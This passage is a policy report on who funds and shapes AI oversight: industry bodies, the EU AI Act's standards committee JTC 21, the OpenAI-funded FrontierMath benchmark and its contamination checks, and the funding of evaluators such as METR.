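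The Forum also helps pay for outside research through its AI Safety Fund. The four founding companies and several philanthropists, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Its main purpose was to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, initially administered it with advice from a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers.

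This arrangement made it harder for one company to reward a friendly researcher, but developers still had a say in which projects received money. The fund's purpose had already narrowed the choice. It suited researchers who wanted to study weapons risks, while anyone studying how chatbots affect employment would have had to find funding elsewhere.

### Does an open industry body mislead less?

A legislator who reads the Forum's advice on minimum access can see that developers wrote it, and can ask evaluators whether they agree. Guidance from the Partnership is harder to weigh. Its partner list includes the ACLU, UNICEF and the human rights group Article 19, and a reader may assume that they endorsed a particular report or could have stopped it. VentureBeat found in 2020 that the Partnership named its members but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a policy paper. When contributors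 aren't disclosed, a paper can gain credibility from civil society groups that had little to do with it.

MLCommons carries less of this risk because it presents itself as an engineering consortium and a buyer can judge AILuminate partly by its published method. But a buyer who sees "Good" beside a chatbot's name may not know that developers helped write the grading standard.

Non-profits have some power in the Partnership because they hold half the seats on its board. But an evenly split board can easily end up taking no position. If company directors oppose a ban on a product and non-profit directors support it, neither half can outvote the other. Disagreement among the partners can also keep a project from taking a position. Taking no position looks neutral, but it benefits whoever is already selling the product.

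Mixed membership has probably influenced which subjects the Partnership takes up. An association of developers only would have had less reason to report that its members' transparency efforts ignored workers. The case studies on synthetic media are also useful, because they put companies' accounts of their own practices on the public record. There is much less evidence that civil society partners have changed what companies build or sell. Lyons mentioned changes in 2020 but gave few details, and endorsements such as OpenAI's do not show what a company would have done otherwise.

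Organisations with similar views on facial recognition have made different choices about membership of the Partnership on AI. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not on the partner list in the 2025 annual report, for reasons that are not known. The ACLU, which also campaigned against facial recognition, is still on the list, and one of its lawyers, Esha Bhandari, was a director of the Partnership in 2024.

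## The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act

Most of the EU's AI Act of 2024 concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that schools, employers and courts use. Its requirements are broad. For instance, a company must reduce a system's risks to an "acceptable" level, which the Act does not define. The EU left such details to harmonised standards, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

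Companies can comply with the AI Act without using harmonised standards, but few are likely to. *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, calls the standards the easiest way to follow the law. It adds that most companies with high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own compliance. A company can therefore check its product against a standard that its own employees helped to write.

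### From the Commission's request to a cited standard

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In June 2021 the two organisations set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write AI standards. The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard normally goes through five stages:

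1. The Commission asks for standards on particular subjects. Its request of May 2023 covered ten, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and it issued an amended request in 2025.
2. Experts draft the text in JTC 21's working groups, which decide by consensus. At this stage they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote on the draft.
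4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. Each takes its position from a "mirror committee" of its own members.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has no legal effect before then, and EU governments and the European Parliament can still object afterwards.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but do not write or vote on them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the requirements' level of detail.

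The work fell well behind schedule. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the board overseeing JTC 21 adopted emergency measures in October 2025. The board allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry vote was positive. It also asked for small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Some experts raised concerns, and JTC 21's chair drew up a plan to take account of them.

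*Horizon Scanner*, a December 2026 briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission had cited the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. It covers the quality management systems that companies must have for high-risk AI.

### Where an unpaid expert drops out

To improve the standard on bias in AI systems, a university lawyer who studies discrimination must join her national standards body, which usually charges a fee, and ask it to send her to JTC 21. Then she has to learn the procedures and find the drafts. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi, who works on standards for ETUC, said that taking part in meetings while gathering her organisation's comments was a full-time job.

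The lawyer is most likely to give up during the drafting, when her knowledge would be most useful. If she returns for the public enquiry, she must persuade the group to reopen wording it has already agreed on. The October 2025 measures made returning late even harder, because they assigned six drafts to people who were already active.

A large company can divide the same work among several employees. For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money and were often frustrated. Companies may also have a text ready. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions.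 A company can then submit its internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

Much of this difference does not appear in membership lists. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards, although such committees can have more than a hundred members on paper.

Companies also have an advantage when countries vote, because a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions all turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. Recollections from a few participants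 show that the practice occurs, but not how often it decides a vote.

The national committees that publish their membership are mostly made up of business representatives. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet) puts the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but can influence how firmly the delegation defends it.

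The group also objected to Microsoft hosting a JTC 21 meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024, as the EU was about to adopt the AI Act. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that the national body organising each meeting chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next one, in Bath. Providing a free meeting room is much weaker evidence of influence than having a team write the text.

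### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal any participant's identity or affiliation without prior consent. The Commission quotes the full sentence, but Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a general ban on such disclosure.

Corporate Europe Observatory built its own list of 143 names instead. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added people whom others had clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

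| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Outside these four groups | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. The group could not confirm everyone's membership and acknowledged the list was incomplete, but several of its sources thought it looked accurate.

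The European Commission replied on 8 January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts and that it had no official breakdown of them. It did not dispute the main finding and acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants. It also said that civil society experts were clearly more numerous than in the work on other safety laws.

The missing names could change the business share considerably. If there were exactly 200 members, the share would fall to 39% if none of the other 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and rise to 68% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That is doubtful, because a consultant can use a seat on JTC 21 to attract clients, while a civil servant has less to gain from mentioning one.

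The figures also give less evidence of American technology companies' influence than the study's subtitle, *How Big Tech sets its own AI standards*, suggests. Nearly a quarter of the 54 company representatives, about 13 people, worked for American firms, as many as the study found from civil society. More than half worked for European companies, most of which had only one representative. The claim that a few very large companies dominate therefore rests mainly on interviews with more than ten participants. Gornet also concludes that large multinationals are over-represented and hold considerable influence in Europe's standards organisations.

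A later survey appears to contradict the study. In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire asking which interests experts represented. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people answered, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

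Both claims could be true of the same committee, depending on who counts as independent. Assuming that none of the 29 people outside the four groups works for industry, the non-business share of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample is 45% if its 24 consultants count as business, which gives business a majority. If the consultants count as independents, the non-business share is 62% and business is in the minority.

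### Consultants, academics and self-declared interests

Consultants are hard to classify because they do not have to say publicly whom they represent. At a JTC 21 meeting, other participants hear only an expert's name and country. Deloitte and Ernst & Young, which both advise many businesses, each have several people on the committee. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to sit on national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. The study identifies no such contract, so the evidence is again testimony. Consultancies may also have their own interest in complicated standards, which create demand for advice.

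Classifying academics poses a similar problem. The study classifies people by the organisation they represent, so a professor whose laboratory depends on grants from Google would count as academia. It does not report how many of its 23 academics and think tank staff have company funding. It also found two people who had recently left Huawei for other organisations and still sat on the committee. Someone who moves from a company to a university changes category immediately but may keep the same views and contacts.

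Self-declaration does not solve this. A freelance expert with one large client could honestly tick "independent" because nobody employs her. Not all groups described as civil society fit a strict definition of the term, either. The Commission names 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit among the civil society organisations active in JTC 21, but Equinet is a network whose members are equality bodies that governments set up by law.

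There is little evidence that any industry-funded group has sat on JTC 21 as civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory was looking for corporate influence but did not name such a group, and the Commission's replies do not mention one. One could still have taken part, because the membership is confidential and neither source examines who funds the civil society members.

Companies also have less reason to disguise themselves in JTC 21 than in a public campaign. OpenAI's coalition in California gained credibility from the names of child-safety groups. Posing as a charity would gain a company little in JTC 21, because it can join openly through a national body and votes belong to countries rather than interest groups. A company could more plausibly conceal itself by hiring a consultant who does not disclose the client, since this could let it speak through a national body it cannot join itself.

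### The four publicly funded organisations

An EU regulation from 2012 gives small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers a right to representation in standard-setting. One organisation represents each of them. Officials call the four "Annex III organisations" because they must meet the eligibility criteria in Annex III of the regulation.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
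|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized businesses | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The grants cover these organisations' work on all kinds of standards, not only those for AI. The Commission consults the four before it makes a request, and they can take part in the technical discussions. CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request* describes how ETUC joined the group that prepared for the AI request and commented on the draft in 2022. In October 2025 ANEC presented a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights.

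However, none of the four can vote. They can persuade a working group to change a sentence, but the national delegations make the strategic decisions. They also have no automatic right to attend meetings of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or its electrical counterpart, the IEC, where some European standards originate. Dornier said that following both European and international work would require twice the resources.

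SBS represents businesses, so it is not a civil society organisation as defined earlier. But Corporate Europe Observatory calls all four civil society organisations, which shows how easily a count of "societal" members can include business. Small firms do not always want what Microsoft wants. They cannot send a team to several countries, and international standards are less useful to a firm that sells in only one country. But a small AI developer may be just as keen as a large one to avoid expensive tests.

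SBS also has the most important position of the four. Working Group 2 is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which is how a company shows that it complies. A working group's leader has some influence over deciding when the group has reached consensus. On 14 October 2025 the group agreed unanimously on the draft of the quality management standard, which later became the first standard that the Commission cited for the AI Act.

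All four depend on the Commission to some extent. An evaluation it published in June 2025 found that EU funding mostly offset their costs of taking part in standard-setting. This protects them from industry pressure, but the institution that requests and approves the standards also funds the organisations meant to criticise them. The funding has not stopped ETUC from criticising the EU's approach. Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that the EU cannot hand decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations.

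### The case for company experts

The main reasons the European Commission gives for involving industry are that turning a legal duty into a technical specification requires highly technical skills, and that companies are the main users of the result. An expert who has never run a large AI system might require more records than any company could store, or propose a test that gives a different answer each time. Company engineers are more likely to notice such mistakes before the standard is finished.

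Jan Ellsberger, the director-general of ETSI, told Euronews that standards are also finished sooner when industry is more committed to them. ETSI is a third European standards organisation, which the Commission left out of its request. Giorgi, one of the critics, accepted that there was some advantage in leaving technical details to standards, because laws that contained them all would be even more complex.

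Writing the AI Act's standards takes more than technical skill. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. For example, an engineer can measure how often a hiring system rejects women and men, but she can't determine from those rates how large a difference the law should allow.

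According to an expert who sat on both the international and European committees, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on how organisations should manage their AI. A Microsoft employee edited both the standard and the corresponding European project. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, objected that the standard dealt with organisations and their processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products.

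The word "risk" also had different meanings in the two texts. The AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, while the international standard covers risks to the organisation. The expert said the second meaning would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

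The companies that wanted the international standard did not get it, which is evidence against the claim that they simply write their own rules. But the expert also said that nobody on the ISO/IEC committee had challenged its definition of risk until the question came up in JTC 21. Sources described the ISO/IEC committee as almost entirely large technology companies. Its members had plenty of technical knowledge, but their employers had no reason to object to a definition that suited them. That knowledge is a good reason to include company engineers, but it does not justify leaving them in the majority.

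### The Ombudsman's inquiry and the proposed remedies

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. She opened an inquiry on 26 September and asked how the Commission ensured that the process of developing the standards was transparent, inclusive and accountable (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

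The complaint proposed four changes, modelled partly on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups:

- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- It should ensure that consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The committees' minutes and working documents should be public.
- The Commission should make the representation of different interests more balanced.

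Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice partly support the complaint. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and said that the Commission must monitor how private organisations develop them. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to finished standards, but it did not decide whether the public should also see minutes or lists of participants.

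The Commission argued that a draft is not yet law, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to it or to the papers behind it. It also said that releasing such papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. It said the rules for expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under the same rule, no company that provides AI systems could take part in JTC 21.

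That is a good argument against copying the expert group rules in full, but not against the first two proposals. Company engineers could name their employers, and consultants their clients, without having to leave. A list of employers would not let anyone copy a standard. The Commission had also cited data protection as a reason not to publish the list of participants, and some individuals may have good reasons for privacy. CEN and CENELEC could still publish the number of experts from each company without naming anyone.

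Publishing minutes is harder to decide on, because readers could see which company had asked for a weaker requirement, but participants might settle more of their differences before the meeting. Neither kind of disclosure would help an unpaid expert stay on the committee. She would need to be paid for her time, and the Commission already offers some grants to experts from academia and civil society. Gornet suggests writing standards for specific uses of AI, because requirements that apply to every system tend to be vague. An expert who cares only about hiring, for example, might then have fewer meetings to attend, although a small organisation would find it harder to follow separate standards for every use.

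The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate. Public officials would then make the decisions that critics do not want to leave to private organisations. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) records that in April Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and tried to include different groups. She said the secrecy of agendas, minutes and membership remained an important issue, and asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

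The European Ombudsman announced the inquiry's outcome on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Anjinho held the Commission responsible, although it had argued that the procedures of CEN and CENELEC were their own affair. The Ombudsman can make recommendations but cannot force the Commission to follow them. The experts have already finished the quality management standard, so any new transparency rules would mainly affect the drafts still in progress.

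## FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by OpenAI

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. It consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies the progress of AI, developed the benchmark with money from OpenAI, whose models it is used to test.

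A mathematics score indicates how well a model can reason through long, unfamiliar problems. Although it is not a safety result, it can affect how closely a developer or official examines a model and what safeguards they expect. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the EU's AI Act and the British government's testing of AI models both depend partly on benchmarks being valid. If a sponsor can improve its score in ways that its rivals can't, officials may misjudge which models need the most attention.

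### What OpenAI bought

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, sets out the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a "holdout set" of 50.
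- Epoch can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch can't share the problems or answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch therefore had editorial control over its own test results, but OpenAI had exclusive access to the test. OpenAI later paid for a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4, and Epoch kept more of that set to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the position in 2026, before Epoch corrected the benchmark:

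| Part of FrontierMath | Private problems | Problems OpenAI can see | Solutions OpenAI can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The Tier 4 holdout is the stronger safeguard because a company that has a problem but not its solution can still pay a mathematician to solve it.

### What Epoch told contributors

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, on which earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

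An Epoch contractor drew attention to OpenAI's funding in January, in a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had required the people who wrote problems to sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email. The contractor thought most of them had taken these precautions to mean that only Epoch would ever run the test. The precautions protected the problems from other AI companies, but not from OpenAI, which owned them.

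Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. He said the contract had "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one.

In a fuller statement later that month, Epoch accepted more of the blame and said the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are consistent if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but let it mention an unnamed AI company. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor what kind of sponsor was involved, though perhaps not that the sponsor would receive their solutions.

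OpenAI shares responsibility for the delay in telling the public. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but OpenAI granted it only shortly before announcing o3. The contractor's post notes that Ars Technica meanwhile told its readers that the problems remained unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%

OpenAI had run the December test itself, so the news about its access raised doubts about the score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. He also mentioned the holdout set as a safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until Epoch had run its own test. He promised an "airtight" test on problems OpenAI had never seen,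 according to Montti, who covered the dispute for Search Engine Journal.

An OpenAI employee, quoted in a summary that the user bruce posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said his team had downloaded the problems long after it had finalised the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. The denial is specific, but outsiders could not check it.

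On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own result for o3, about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The two tests differed in several ways, so the gap of 15 percentage points is less damning than it looks.

One difference was the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another reasoning benchmark, had tested the December version of o3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the foundation as saying that the public release was a different model, tuned for chat and use in products.

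OpenAI may also have used better supporting software or let the model do more computing on each problem, which can make a large difference. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the December version scored 76% on ARC Prize's own benchmark with a low computing limit and 88% with a high one.

The problems had also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290. A score of 25% on the first set means about 45 correct answers. Suppose the later set contained all 180 problems and o3 failed every new one. Its score would fall to 45 out of 290, or about 16%. On that assumption, the new problems could account for much of the gap, but not all.

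BusinessGhana adds that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's, which is good evidence that the test conditions mattered a lot. The gap is also some evidence against OpenAI having trained the released model on the answers, because that model would then have done well on Epoch's test too. But customers who had read about the 25% score in December could not buy the model that achieved it.

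### Scores on the hidden problems

A better check for cheating is to compare a model's scores on problems OpenAI can see with its scores on problems Epoch has held back. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* did this for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch later did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| OpenAI model | Part of the benchmark | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
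| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both did better on the hidden problems than on the visible ones, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch found no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro had been fitted to the visible problems, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences between the two sets was statistically significant.

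The comparison would be more convincing if it included another company's models, because the hidden problems may be easier. If a Google model solved 50% of the hidden Tier 4 problems and only 5% of the visible ones, GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on the visible problems would look suspiciously high. But there are only 48 problems in total, so a few lucky answers could produce a difference of that size.

### Epoch's funders and customers since 2025

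Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about company funding and access to data before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It now publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has given about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Its donations make up more than 95% of the total for which Epoch gives amounts, so Epoch appears to depend far more on one philanthropic funder than on any developer.

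The same page lists Epoch's work with companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not what they paid. The work includes model evaluations and new benchmarks. Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its partners.

xAI's contract shows how this can work. xAI paid Epoch and gave it computing credits to test Grok 4, without a confidentiality agreement, and Epoch committed to publishing the results whatever they were. Grok 4 then scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch did follow xAI's advice on the maximum length of the model's answers, but the payment plainly did not buy a flattering number.

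Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains will give it more money when its work matters most. These investments give it a financial interest in the success of an industry it measures. Its funding page does not name the companies it invests in.

### Corrections and new records

In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After human checks the figure rose to 42%, according to the page for the corrected version of 12 June (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, including 43 in Tier 4.

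Epoch's funding page lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026 under OpenAI, which suggests OpenAI paid for at least part of the review. Like every other developer, OpenAI has an interest in corrections, because errors in the answer key can cause a model's correct answers to be marked wrong. Leaving known errors in place would still have been worse than correcting them. Epoch had earlier received $70,000 from Coefficient Giving to improve the benchmark.

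Models were meanwhile improving on Tier 4, the hardest problems. Before the corrections, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the best score from 19% to 31%, and it later put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%. In September 2026 Epoch announced a harder test, FrontierMath Erdős, according to its *AI in math*. The test has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August.

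The same page reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 points to 167. OpenAI's payments therefore did not stop Epoch from publishing a comparison that favoured a rival.

Changes to OpenAI's launch post show why it helps to have someone else publish scores. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of the post. The score OpenAI listed for Fable 5.1 on one benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% in about three hours and later rose to 83%. OpenAI said it was normal to adjust figures between a draft and the final version, but these changes came after publication.

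### What early access is worth

A sponsor that sees a test early can gain an advantage without training a model on the answers, even if every score Epoch publishes is correct. Suppose a developer tries 20 ways of training a small model. It runs each version on 237 FrontierMath problems and uses the method that scores best to train its next large model. A rival without the problems has to wait for Epoch to publish a score for a finished model, and that score shows how well the model did but not which training choices helped.

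Several people raised this under the contractor's post, and one pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems does not cover it. Others thought the harm was small. OpenAI already has many hard problems to practise on, and any company whose model Epoch tests over the internet could, in principle, recover the questions from its logs. Because of that risk, Epoch tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on another company's servers. The OpenAI employee's denial covered this use of FrontierMath, but only for o1 and o3.

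A benchmark's owner can prevent the advantage by hiding the test from all developers, as MLCommons did with the official prompts for its chatbot safety benchmark, or by offering everyone the same access. Epoch AI chose equal access for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of problems that no mathematician has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot. Epoch sells access to the programs that check answers and promises uniform terms and no exclusive deals, though a large company can afford this access more easily than a university can. The funding page lists OpenAI in connection with these programs.

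### Benchmarks as public infrastructure

Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund benchmarks as they fund other scientific measurement. They propose public institutes, modelled on the American standards agency NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, with legal protection from the companies whose models they test. The institutes would keep current test questions secret but publish how they choose question writers, check for leaks and retire old questions.

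Their economic argument is that a good benchmark helps many people who do not pay for it. In their model, society gains V(B) from a benchmark of validity B, but a private producer receives only αV(B), where α is between 0 and 1. If I is the amount invested and C(I) its cost, the best level of investment for society satisfies:

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The producer instead stops at the lower level where:

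αV′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Suppose a $1 million audit of the answer key would save regulators and buyers $3 million in mistakes. If α is 0.2, the producer would get back only $600,000, so it would skip the audit. Exclusive access gives a sponsor a private reason to pay, which may be why a company would fund a benchmark that its rivals also use.

Esposito and Zhang do not give a budget. A LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times the number OpenAI commissioned. Even $2 million is a small sum for a government. But models outperformed people on SuperGLUE, an earlier language benchmark, within 18 months of its introduction, and a public institute would need to replace its benchmarks in many subjects, with each replacement harder to write than the last.

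Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation, to show that the necessary experts are scarce. The premium over people's usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The data cover law, medicine, engineering and finance, so they are only indirect evidence of what it costs to hire mathematicians. The company also has a commercial interest in expert judgement being seen as scarce.

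Keeping a benchmark's questions secret stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them, a drawback that their model leaves out. In the model, disclosing the questions only makes a benchmark less valid, because developers can then prepare for them. FrontierMath was in use for about a year and a half before Epoch corrected errors in 42% of its problems. A public institute could pay independent mathematicians to check hidden questions under confidentiality agreements, which would make every new test more expensive.

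## METR and other non-profit evaluators of frontier models

Developers usually publish a system card, a document that reports their tests and safeguards, with a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, traced every evaluation in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders.

The researchers mapped 519 evaluations. Developers ran about 353 of them (68%) themselves, and others ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Developers are sometimes open about these payments. Google DeepMind, for example, pays its outside testers for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced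 AI.

A small set of foundations, companies and governments funds the outside evaluators, and researchers found this funding significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Such a test compares the actual funding with a baseline in which each grant comes from a funder chosen at random. If 20 funders made 60 grants between them, for example, each would make about three by chance, so luck could hardly explain a funder that made 20. But concentration can easily exceed that baseline, because few foundations take an interest in AI safety and those that do tend to fund several groups.

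The count starts from system cards, so it misses any test that a developer did not cite. The 68% figure also counts a quick test of one skill the same as an investigation that lasted weeks. The researchers could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and undisclosed grants could make the true network more or less concentrated.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes a field with few evaluators. It lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators, alongside a few government agencies, and notes that developers take part voluntarily. An evaluator that loses access to one large developer therefore loses much of its work. The developer would also struggle to replace an evaluator that officials and journalists trust, so each has some leverage over the other.

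### METR's rule against company money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its named donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. No AI developer is among the named donors, but METR does not list amounts, so readers cannot tell whether one donor dominates.

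METR also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", and repeats this rule in *Why donate?*. It previously allowed gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR accepts what it calls "significant" free use of AI companies' models. Companies normally charge for this by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. METR uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If it raised $20 million in donations and received tokens that would otherwise have cost it $5 million, companies would be supplying a fifth of its resources without appearing on its donor list.

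Losing free access would matter most for unreleased models, because METR can't buy access to them. It could keep evaluating models already on sale by buying tokens, though this would be expensive.

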